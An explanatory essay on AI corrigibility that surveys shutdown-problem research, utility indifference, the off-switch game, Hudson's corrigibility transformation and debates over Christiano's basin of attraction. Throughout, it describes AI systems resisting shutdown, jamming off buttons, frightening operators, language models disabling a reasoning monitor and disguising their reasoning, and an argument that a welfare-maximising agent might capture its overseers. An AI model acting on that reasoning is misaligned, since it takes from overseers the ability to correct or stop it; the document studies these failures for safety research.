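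The experiments so far give more support to the sceptics. The CoinRun agent's two parts valued different things, some of Mishra and colleagues' models reasoned towards one answer and chose another, and Betley and colleagues saw harmful behaviour without a common aim. But these were either small networks or models given brief, unusual training, so they are weak evidence about systems trained for a long time on difficult tasks. Testers can directly measure whether a model keeps to one target over a long task.

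I don't think a designer should count on either answer. If a system has one fixed goal, a mistake in that goal affects everything the system does. If its goals depend on the context, a good result in one context is weak evidence about the next. Betley and colleagues' models gave harmful answers more often when asked to reply in the format of computer code, like the replies they had trained on. Some seemed well behaved in ordinary conversation and gave harmful answers only in that format.

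## Building goals that accept correction

Training can leave a system with the wrong target, so its designers need to be able to change the target later. But a system that reliably pursues its target has a reason to stop them. Suppose a warehouse robot scores 10 points for finishing a job and nothing for stopping halfway, and there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the shutdown button before it finishes. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If it jams the button, it loses 1 point for the delay but is certain to finish, so it scores 9.

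The same reasoning applies to almost any job, and it favours jamming more strongly as the robot gets better at it. A new job is no better for the robot than shutdown, because either way the first job goes unfinished. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that even a system that learns what its programmers intended still judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Some language models already behave similarly. Schlatter et al. (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to.

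### What a correctable system has to do

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that tolerates correction and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. Under their definition, it should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems, so those systems must be corrigible too.

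They then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button, and list five conditions for its utility function:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

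The third condition is there because an agent that gains from shutdown might do something harmful to make its operators press the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops this condition, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may reasonably encourage people to stop it. It also requires good behaviour only in specified circumstances, since people may want different responses to a shutdown request in different situations.

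Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of penalising the agent for jamming the button, lying about it, and so on. The agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways of doing so that the definition of "deception" had missed. They would rather not build an agent that runs such a search, even if they expected the search to fail.

### Compensation for being switched off

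Another approach is to give the robot s points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + 0.5s. Jamming it is still worth 9, so the robot jams it if s is below 8. Suppose the robot can also spend 1 point on frightening its operators into pressing the button for certain. That is worth s − 1, so the robot frightens them if s is above 12. If s is between 8 and 12, the robot leaves both the button and the operators alone.

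That range shrinks as the robot becomes more skilful. If either trick lowers its score by only 0.1 points, s has to be between 9.8 and 10.2, and if both lower it by almost nothing, only 10 will do. The right value of s also changes during the job, because a robot that finds a quicker route has more to lose from shutdown.

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps the figure right by recalculating it:

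```
score if pressed  =  shutdown score
                     + expected score if not pressed
                     − expected shutdown score
```

The two shutdown terms cancel on average, so the robot expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

| What the robot does | If nobody presses | If somebody presses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 10 |
| Jams the button | 9 | 9 |
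| Mends a loose wire in the button | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The robot now loses a point by jamming the button and gains nothing. But the last row shows that it won't mend the button either, even if the repair lowers its score by only a tenth of a point. Since a press doesn't lower its score, the robot has nothing to gain from a working button. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however little the repair lowers the score and however badly shutdown would go without it. In their example, an agent that writes the software for machines on a building site won't take even a moment to make them halt when someone presses the button, even if its shutdown score heavily penalises machines that keep running. The formula subtracts the expected shutdown score, so anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, treats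 a minus sign in front of a utility function as a warning in itself.

The compensation also rewards the robot for arranging its own shutdown whenever it has bad luck, which breaks the third condition. Suppose the robot scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so the expected score "if not pressed" would rise to 10, and the robot would receive that much in compensation after tails. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating what would have happened without the press might solve this. They consider the neglect of the button harder to fix, because it follows from the balancing itself.

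They also found that the last two conditions conflict. An agent that maximises its ordinary goal until someone presses the button can't use any resources to maintain the button, while one that preserves its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Aran Nayebi has since proposed a lexicographic utility function, which puts several goals in a strict order of priority, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the proposal as provably meeting the criteria for corrigibility. Designers using this function would still have to word the higher-priority goals so that they don't require endless checking.

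Even "shut down" needs a definition. If an agent is told to shut down while it is constructing a building, halting its cranes at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the building first would keep part of the agent running for days.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a robot a different reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can bypass the human and act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the basic version, in which the human knows the action's utility, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

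Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot keeps the button working because it can learn from the human's decision whether the action is good. Unlike the compensated robot, it would accept a loss of up to 6 points to repair a broken wire.

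If the human judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

```
0.6 × 10 × (1 − e)  −  0.4 × 20 × e   =   6 − 14e
```

which falls to zero at about e = 0.43. Beyond that, the robot does better to switch itself off. With these numbers it never bypasses the human, however poor the human's judgement, because acting without permission is worth less than doing nothing. That changes as the robot becomes more confident.

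| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring | Defers if e is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 | switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 | bypasses the human |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 | bypasses the human |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure it is right will overrule a human who is wrong one time in thirty. This is the right decision if the robot's confidence is justified, but people need the off switch most when the robot is confident and mistaken.

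Uncertainty doesn't make a system accept correction if the system is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever turns out to produce it. Its programmers expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. Instead, the system investigates which drugs satisfy people most, and resists attempts to stop it from drugging them. The programmers' complaints can change its estimate of what satisfies people, but not its goal of maximising satisfaction.

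According to *The Oversight Game*, later work by Garber and colleagues showed that even an aligned agent may resist shutdown if it knows something the human doesn't. For example, a robot that can tell steam from smoke may expect its operator to mistake steam for smoke and stop it unnecessarily.

In the forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto objects that the game assumes most of what designers need to achieve, a robot whose goal is already to satisfy human preferences. Hudson adds that the game's lead author would probably agree, since the paper was never meant as a complete solution. The game does show that a robot with roughly the right goal has a reason to keep its off switch, but designers mostly want the switch for robots with the wrong goal.

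### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method works with wrong goals too. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes almost any goal and changes what the agent is paid for:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse corrections that arrive through designated channels. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses corrections and one that accepts them.
2. For each action, predict how much long-run reward the old goal would yield if the agent refused.
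3. Make that prediction the reward for both versions of the action, and pay it as soon as the agent has chosen.
4. Add a small bonus for choosing the version that accepts.
5. Have the agent care only about this immediate payment.

Hudson's post compares the free refusal to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button. This sounds like the opposite of a safety measure, but it makes every other way of avoiding shutdown a waste of effort. With a bonus of 1, the warehouse robot's choices look like this:

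| What the robot does | Requests | Old goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the button alone | accepts | 5 | 11 |
| Jams the button | refuses | 9 | 9 |
| Jams the button | accepts | 9 | 10 |

Under the old goal, the robot no longer needs to jam the button because it can refuse a request. Under the transformed goal, it has no reason to refuse either. It also gains nothing by provoking a request, because it receives the bonus whether or not one arrives.

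Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive corrections through the designated channels, in any set of future situations, wouldn't change which actions are best. An agent with a corrigible goal never chooses an action in order to avoid such a correction, though it may still resist a thief who tries to reprogram it. Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself. Until a correction arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have under the original goal, and no other corrigible goal can make it perform better. This comparison assumes that the agent's environment responds to its actions, not its goal.

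The agent also receives its reward before its action takes effect, so an action that tampers with the reward comes too late to increase it.

The transformed robot still won't mend the wire, since a repair that lowers its score under the old goal by 0.1 also lowers the new reward by 0.1. Hudson acknowledges that the method also doesn't discourage actions that block corrections without lowering the old score, so designers have to ensure that disrupting the correction channels lowers that score at least slightly. An agent may also disable its own shutdown as a side effect of something useful. The method thus removes the agent's motive to sabotage the channels but doesn't motivate it to maintain them, which the 2015 requirements also call for.

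The design needs a further step to cover other agents that the robot creates. Under the old goal, a helper that accepts correction is worth less than one that resists it, because somebody might switch off the first before it finishes its work. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse corrections on its helpers' behalf as well, calculates the rewards as if it had refused them, and adds a penalty for creating agents that don't pass corrigibility on. The penalty exceeds the largest possible difference in value between actions, so no advantage can outweigh it. But somebody has to list the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Elsewhere in the paper, Hudson argues against banning ways of blocking shutdown one by one, because designers will miss some. The same objection applies to this list.

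### Shutdown tiles and supervised fruit

Hudson tested the transformation in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent must cross two tiles to reach its goal, and each tile switches it off nine times in ten unless the agent has pressed a button that disables the tile. Only one tile is a designated channel. The agent should disable the other tile, cross the designated one and accept shutdown if it comes. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times, with these results when both tiles were active:

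| Training method | Accepted designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 62.5% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

The 89 per cent figure is close to the maximum, because the tile sends a request only 90 per cent of the time. The agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the tile instead, as the theory predicts. When the designated tile was already off, the transformed agents reached the goal in every run, so accepting shutdown hadn't made them worse at the task.

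In the other grid world, the agent earns a point for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers a correction that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit afterwards. Standard agents picked about eight supervised fruits per test and nearly always refused the correction. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit, so they collected fewer ripe fruits. The transformed agents accepted the correction in 95 to 98 per cent of tests.

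A large reward for accepting correction worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96 per cent, but reached only 74 per cent where it was scarce. The paper gives conflicting explanations for the lower figure. The main text reports that these agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a correction, while an appendix says they did not do this and attributes the result to the rarity of the reward.

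Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using only prompts. He gave the models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat without getting caught by a monitor that read their reasoning. When they had a command that disabled the monitor, they used it 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 1 per cent with the transformed goal. But the transformed prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so this mainly shows that they followed an instruction. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17 per cent to almost none, though nearly all of those attempts came from one model.

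A commenter on Hudson's post objects that someone must first learn how valuable each action is when the agent refuses corrections, and that this seems safe only in a simulation. Hudson replies that a pretrained model would need much less of this practice, and that training any powerful agent carries the same risk.

A more serious worry is that a system may not learn the transformed goal in training. The CoinRun agent had a correct reward and still learned to run to the wall. If a system ends up with the old goal, its designers have given it a way to refuse shutdown without losing anything. Hudson answers that the reward always favours accepting shutdown over refusing it, and that a network may well not learn to care about the long term, because that needs its own training signal. The tile experiment supports the first claim for small networks. The second is a guess, and it looks weaker for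 language models that companies train on long tasks.

### Correction as the only goal

Each design so far combines a willingness to accept correction with some other goal. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes dropping the other goal. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024) quotes Harms's description of an agent that "robustly and cautiously reflects on itself", regarding itself as flawed. The post interprets the proposal as an agent that does what its user would want if fully informed, so it wouldn't turn King Midas's dinner to gold.

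A warehouse robot of this kind would sort boxes only because its operators had asked it to. It would mend the wire because they can't correct it if the button is broken. It would also avoid the conflict between the last two of the 2015 conditions, since repairs wouldn't take time away from a separate goal. Supporters add that such an agent would help fix remaining flaws in its own corrigibility. That is a claim about how targets change over time, and it needs separate evidence.

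The phrase "fully informed" creates a difficulty. If the operator presses the button and the robot believes that a better-informed operator wouldn't have, the description seems to allow the robot to carry on, like the confident robot in the off-switch game. A defender could reply that a robot that regards itself as flawed should doubt this belief too, so it should stop first and explain afterwards. That rule is sensible, but it has to be part of the target, and nobody has yet written the target down precisely enough to train or check it. The post also leaves open how to verify that an AI is genuinely corrigible, and what it should do when different users' corrections conflict.

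### Leaving some outcomes uncompared

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes keeping the agent's ordinary goal but removing some of its preferences. The agent has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. This deliberately violates the first condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires an agent to be able to compare any two gambles.

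Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a robot is indifferent between a short run worth 5 points and a long run worth 10, raising the long run to 11 will make the robot prefer it. A robot with no preference between them still has none after the increase, so a small improvement can't lead it to extend its run.

When the warehouse robot considers jamming its button, it compares the results separately for each length of run. If it ends up switched off halfway, it scores 0 if it left the button alone and −1 if it wasted time on jamming. If it runs to the end, it scores 10 or 9. Leaving the button alone is better in both cases. The robot never counts the higher chance of a long run as a benefit, and that chance was its only reason for jamming. (It won't pay to mend the wire either, but Thornley's version of the problem, as *Revisiting the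 shutdown problem* restates it, asks only that the agent shut down on request and not try to prevent or cause the request.)

Hudson objects that such an agent treats surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed, even when the chance is tiny. Suppose somebody has pressed the button, and the shutdown will fail only one time in a million. The robot can use its last seconds to put down a pallet safely or to prepare for the next job. A sensible robot puts down the pallet, but one that ignores how unlikely survival is may prepare for the next job. Hudson concludes that the approach can reduce performance and doesn't guarantee corrigibility. But the loss of performance is hard to avoid, because a robot that accounted for its actual chance of survival in every choice would again have a reason to increase that chance.

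Gaps in preferences can also lead a robot to make bad trades. It might swap a long run worth 10 for a short run, then swap the short run for a long one worth 9, because it has no preference against either swap. It can avoid this by remembering which runs it has given up and refusing any run of the same length that is worth less. Designers would still have to ensure that further training for success on long tasks didn't give the robot the missing preferences.

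### Does a good goal make correction safe?

*The Veto Variable* argues that a system would need special design to accept correction, even if its goal were benevolent. If people can revoke a system's goal at any time, that possibility lowers the expected achievement of the goal, whatever the goal is. The system can therefore raise expected achievement by making an override less likely, provided that some way of doing so doesn't set the goal back more than it helps.

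The argument assumes an agent that has complete and consistent preferences and maximises the expected achievement of its goal. It also assumes that the agent treats its goal as "settled", meaning that it doesn't expect an override to teach it anything about the goal or catch the agent's mistakes. The off-switch robot doesn't treat its goal as settled, and Thornley's agent lacks complete preferences. For an agent with utility indifference or Hudson's transformed reward, an override doesn't lower the score. But if training produces an agent with an ordinary goal instead of one of these designs, the argument applies to that agent.

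The paper's most original claim is that an agent whose goal is human welfare can't wipe out humanity without defeating its purpose, but can still influence its overseers or make itself indispensable, so that nobody ever uses the override. Suppose 800 people oversee a system that serves 8 billion. Even if capturing the overseers made their lives worthless, total welfare would fall by only one part in ten million. If the capture recovered 1 per cent of the goal, the gain would be 100,000 times the loss.

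This calculation weighs everybody's welfare equally and assumes that only the captured overseers are harmed. The second assumption is hard to justify, since billions of people would lose control over a system that affects their lives. If that loss reduced everyone's welfare by more than 1 per cent, the harm would outweigh the gain from capture. The paper treats each of its conditions as a possible way to avoid the argument for capture, and considers the assumption of a settled goal the most important. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that its overseers will catch an error that would otherwise lose half the goal's value. Oversight is then worth 2 per cent of that value, which is more than capture would recover, however many overseers there are.

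*The Veto Variable* concedes that researchers dispute how often real systems treat their goals as settled. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that randomly chosen desires would only bias an agent towards certain choices, and that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent would act to preserve itself. *The Veto Variable* replies that its argument doesn't rely on random desires, because an agent that stops early is less likely to achieve a goal that takes time. This gives the agent a reason to keep running, but it doesn't show how strong that reason is, and *The Veto Variable* accepts that nobody can predict what a given system will do without knowing its strength.

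## Whether errors in the target shrink or grow when a system changes itself

A system that can rewrite its own code, or write its replacement's, can change its target without outside correction. If the target was slightly wrong at the start, the error may persist across versions, grow, or shrink until it hardly matters.

### Judging a change by the present goal

Suppose a warehouse robot's score counts the boxes it moves, but its operators forgot to subtract points for damage. The robot considers adding the missing penalty to its score. It predicts that it would then handle boxes more gently and move 80 an hour instead of 100. The robot judges the change by its current score, which counts only boxes moved, so it rejects the change, although its operators would welcome it.

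Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system pursue it too. This argument applies whether or not the goal is right. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that some utility-maximising agents tend to preserve their goals and others don't, depending on how they evaluate the future.

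Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten games remain. The agent expects to win six of them if it keeps its current utility function, but it would lose all ten after the replacement because it would no longer care which moves it made.

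| Agent | Judges future games by | Expects future moves to come from | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present or its future policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason not to submit the command. The hedonistic agent submits it and, in the worst case, then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent between submitting the command and not, because it doesn't realise that the new utility function would change how it plays, so it may ruin itself by accident.

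*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that a realistic agent keeps its utility function, assuming it changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues proved a result without that assumption: if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions by that same function. Designers don't have to penalise self-modification to get this result, and a penalty could also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code.

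The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. The agent also preserves any mistakes in its utility function, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist designers who want to correct them. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

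### Trusting a successor

An agent usually builds a successor because the successor will be more capable, so it can't predict everything the successor will do and has to trust it on general grounds. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked whether an agent could base that trust on a proof. They studied agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some condition, such as being safe.

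If such an agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this is harder than approving a single action because the agent has to vouch for every judgement the successor might make. If the successor reasons from the same axioms as the agent, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are reliable.

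A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. It applies to formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. An agent that could prove all its own proofs reliable could prove, for example, that if it can prove driving through the wall is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that driving through the wall is safe, and it could prove any other statement the same way. So an agent with consistent axioms can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is trustworthy. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

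The agent can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one, whereas the designers wanted each generation to be more capable. Designers could instead let the successor prove theorems but not act, or limit which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that don't. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results that do establish trust in a successor cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one.

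The obstacle matters less if the agent doesn't require proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on this by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of proof altogether, because a proof about the outside world rests on assumed probabilities, making it no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

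That objection is reasonable for systems that learn from data, as nearly all current ones do. But small doubts compound over many generations. If an agent is 99 per cent sure of each successor and the risks are independent, the chance that 500 successors are all faithful is below 1 per cent. A long chain of successors therefore needs either near-certainty at each step or a way to repair errors. Even a perfect proof of faithfulness would only show that the successor has inherited the goal, including any mistake in it.

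### Wanting what somebody else wants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way that errors in the target could be corrected in *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay with the same title as the paper by Soares and colleagues. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Suppose two warehouse robots have the same list of packing rules, and one of the rules is wrong. The first robot's goal is to follow the list. The second robot's goal is to do what its operators want, and the list is its best guess at what that is. They pack boxes identically. But when each writes the software for its replacement, the first robot copies the list, while the second has a reason to ask the operators to check it. To have that reason, the second robot only needs to know that its operators would prefer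 a correct list, not which rule is wrong.

Christiano concludes that a system can begin with imperfect preferences if they are close enough to the right ones that it wants its overseer's preferences to prevail. It will then tend to design successors that are both more capable and more corrigible, so corrigibility would have a broad basin of attraction. Christiano compares such a system to one walking along the bottom of a ravine, whose sides return it to the path, rather than along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He acknowledges that this picture is simplified, since some small changes to a mind would surely knock it out of the ravine. The designers' task is to build systems whose likely successors remain corrigible.

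He also thinks the basin is easy to enter. A system doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want it to stop when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. Judging whether a plan would mislead somebody is easier than inventing the plan, so a system clever enough to deceive people should also be able to foresee that they would object. A more capable system should also predict its overseer better.

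The argument doesn't cover every system that currently accepts correction. A system that shares its overseer's long-term values, and accepts correction only because it serves those values, may become an adversary as soon as their values differ slightly. The argument also doesn't cover a system that is trying to find out the wrong thing, like the satisfaction-maximiser that Soares and colleagues imagined. Christiano also grants that corrigibility learned from training can fail like any other learned behaviour. The CoinRun agent is an example of such a failure.

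Yudkowsky expects trouble when a system becomes more intelligent. He argues that a system that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might later reconsider the principle of corrigibility and draw extreme conclusions, so people shouldn't rely on such a principle unless it is simple enough to write down and check. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a separate rule that the system could reinterpret. Neither of them has a trained system that could show who is right.

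### A model of the error

The disagreement is easier to follow in a toy model, which is only an illustration. Let e be the size of the error in the target. Each generation keeps a fraction r of the old error and adds 0.1 of new error:

```
new e  =  r × e  +  0.1
```

| r | Start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | settles at 0.2 |
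| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 234 | grows ever faster |

When r is below 1, the error settles at 0.1 / (1 − r), so it never disappears. If r is 0.9 and the starting error is 1, each generation repairs 0.1 of the error and adds 0.1 in new mistakes, so the error stays at 1 even though r is below 1. A designer therefore needs to know whether the error converges and whether people could accept the error that remains.

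A realistic agent that copies its goal has an r of 1. If it could prove that each copy was perfect, the 0.1 would fall to zero, but the original error would remain. To bring r below 1, somebody has to notice part of the error, the system has to make or permit the repair, and the repair has to work. If these steps succeed for 80, 90 and 70 per cent of the error, about half of the error is removed, so r is about 0.5. Christiano's argument is mainly about the second step, whether the system is willing to make or permit the repair. Several of his critics accept that a corrigible system would be willing, but doubt that anybody would notice the important errors or know how to fix them.

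A constant r also leaves out the basin's edge. Suppose a larger error makes a system less willing or less able to repair itself, so that r = 0.5 + 0.4e. The error now has two resting points, 0.25 and 1, and the second is the basin's edge. An error that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.44 after ten generations, but one that starts at 1.1 grows past 15. In this model, corrigibility is stable if the resting point at 0.25 exists, and its basin is broad if the edge is far above that point, so people can accept the first claim without the second.

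### Flaws that testing doesn't reveal

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the supposed basin as ordinary engineering, in which people build a system, watch it fail, work out why and improve it. Corrigibility helps because the system doesn't interfere. But the essay predicts that this process will quickly fix all the detectable problems, then stop before fixing the main ones.

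Its analogy is a builder who has to guarantee that a new type of cargo ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling, but not what salt does to the bolts or how large waves strain the hull, so the builder has to calculate those effects from a theory of ships and storms. A builder who fixed only the problems found on the lake would probably lose the ship.

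For an AI system, the storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. The essay uses examples from human psychology to show what might then go wrong. One person may behave well out of habit until they examine the habit and drop it. Another may do what an imagined mentor would approve of, but only while they believe the mentor knows more than they do. Neither flaw is visible beforehand, even to the person who has it, so willingness to report flaws doesn't help. Fixing a flaw is also difficult in machine learning. The easiest repair is to train against the bad examples testers have found, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the tests.

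In the toy model, different errors therefore have different values of r. Suppose the starting error of 1 is half visible and half hidden, and each half gains 0.05 per generation. Engineers remove four fifths of the visible error each generation and none of the hidden error.

| Generation | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
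| 2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

The engineers see the error fall by almost nine tenths and stay low, while the total ends up higher than it began.

One reply the essay considers is that better tests and better tools for inspecting a network would catch more flaws. It agrees that this would help, but expects the benefit to level off early. Another is that researchers could go through the dangerous changes slowly, testing and retraining as they went, but by then the system might be capable enough to recognise a test and pass it. A third is to read the system's written reasoning, but a habit that the system hasn't yet examined won't appear there.

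A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* asks why there should be no middle stage, in which a system runs into the new problems and reports them while it still wants to. The author replies that there can be such a stage but thinks most of these changes happen quickly, as when a person notices that a habit works against them. The commenter answers that people often take years to change a habit and that loss of religious faith tends to come in stages. The author accepts faith as a decent analogy and compares the human engineers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time.

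Another commenter expects repair to speed up as systems become more capable, because a system that wants to learn what people want can do more of the repair itself. The author replies that such a system would fix only what it regards as errors. They also disagree about a system that, like the off-switch robot, treats correction as evidence about people's wishes. The author worries that it will stop deferring once it has learned enough. The commenter answers that sufficiently surprising evidence, say a billion to one against what the system expected, should always make it look for an explanation it had missed. That is right if the system interprets the evidence correctly, but a system that is mistaken about how to interpret people may conclude that they are confused when they correct it.

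The essay calls this path to advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail", which is more than its argument supports. The estimate comes from imagining flaws that would survive testing and judging how likely each one is, which the essay says is hard to do without bias. The ocean may turn out to be much like the lake. But the essay is right that a low r for visible errors is no evidence about r for hidden ones. It describes better prospects if researchers paused and developed systems whose beliefs and desires people could read and verify, since hidden errors would then become visible.

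### Stability in a million directions

Another objection is that a system can change in many ways. A network with a million parameters can drift in a million independent directions, and a point is an attractor only if the system returns to it after drifting in any of them. If each direction independently has a 99.9999 per cent chance of being one from which the system returns, the chance that all million are safe is only 37 per cent.

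The argument is weak because it assumes that each direction is independent of the others. The same reasoning would show that valleys hardly ever exist, since the ground at the bottom has to rise in every direction. Valleys are common because the same river or glacier shapes all their sides. Similarly, if a system monitors itself for drift and has the goal of undoing it, that one fact could explain why it corrects drift in many directions.

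Defenders of the basin also point out that most of the million directions never matter, because training and self-modification produce only certain kinds of change, which probably lie in relatively few directions. A system that understands its options will avoid the harmful ones, just as people seldom break a drinking glass although most ways of handling one would break it. Someone who doesn't want to commit murder wouldn't take a pill that made them slightly more willing to, even for a large reward.

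Critics answer that errors in corrigibility aren't corrected the way prediction errors are. A program that trains a network to predict text measures the prediction error and adjusts every parameter to reduce it, so the error tends to fall however many parameters there are. Nobody can measure corrigibility in this way, because a corrigible system and a deceptive one can take the same actions. The basin therefore depends on the system monitoring itself, and a change may damage the monitoring, the system's wish to be corrigible or its understanding of what "corrigible" means. Some changes also can't be refused in advance, as a person might refuse a pill, because nobody can preview the effect of an idea before thinking it.

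A small extension of the toy model shows why it isn't enough to check these errors one at a time. Let a be the error in the system's understanding of its overseer and b the error in its self-monitoring, and suppose each makes the other worse:

```
new a  =  0.5a + 0.6b
new b  =  0.6a + 0.5b
```

Either error alone would halve at every generation, but when both are present their sum, a + b, grows by 10% per generation.

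Some errors may never correct themselves. Suppose a system learns how much its overseer loves a close friend and begins to care about the friend as well. It decides to obey the overseer unless the overseer turns against the friend. This exception would hardly ever matter, so the system seems almost perfectly corrigible. But if the overseer asks it to remove all exceptions, it has a reason to keep this one and lie about it. The usual reply is that goals drift this way in any system, corrigible or not, and that more intelligent systems should be better at preventing it. That may be true, but a system could become dangerous before it becomes good at keeping its goals stable. The example also shows that closeness to the target is the wrong measure of safety, because a large error that the system is willing to discuss may be corrected, while a tiny one that it protects persists.

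### Who does the steering

A different way to picture the basin is to imagine a space probe that people can reach only by radio. Its software listens for messages and reprograms the probe when the right one arrives. Many programming languages would work, and engineers on the ground can switch the probe from one to another. If they choose an awkward language, they can still switch back to a convenient one, though it takes a lot of work. If they upload software that doesn't listen to the radio, they can never reprogram the probe again.

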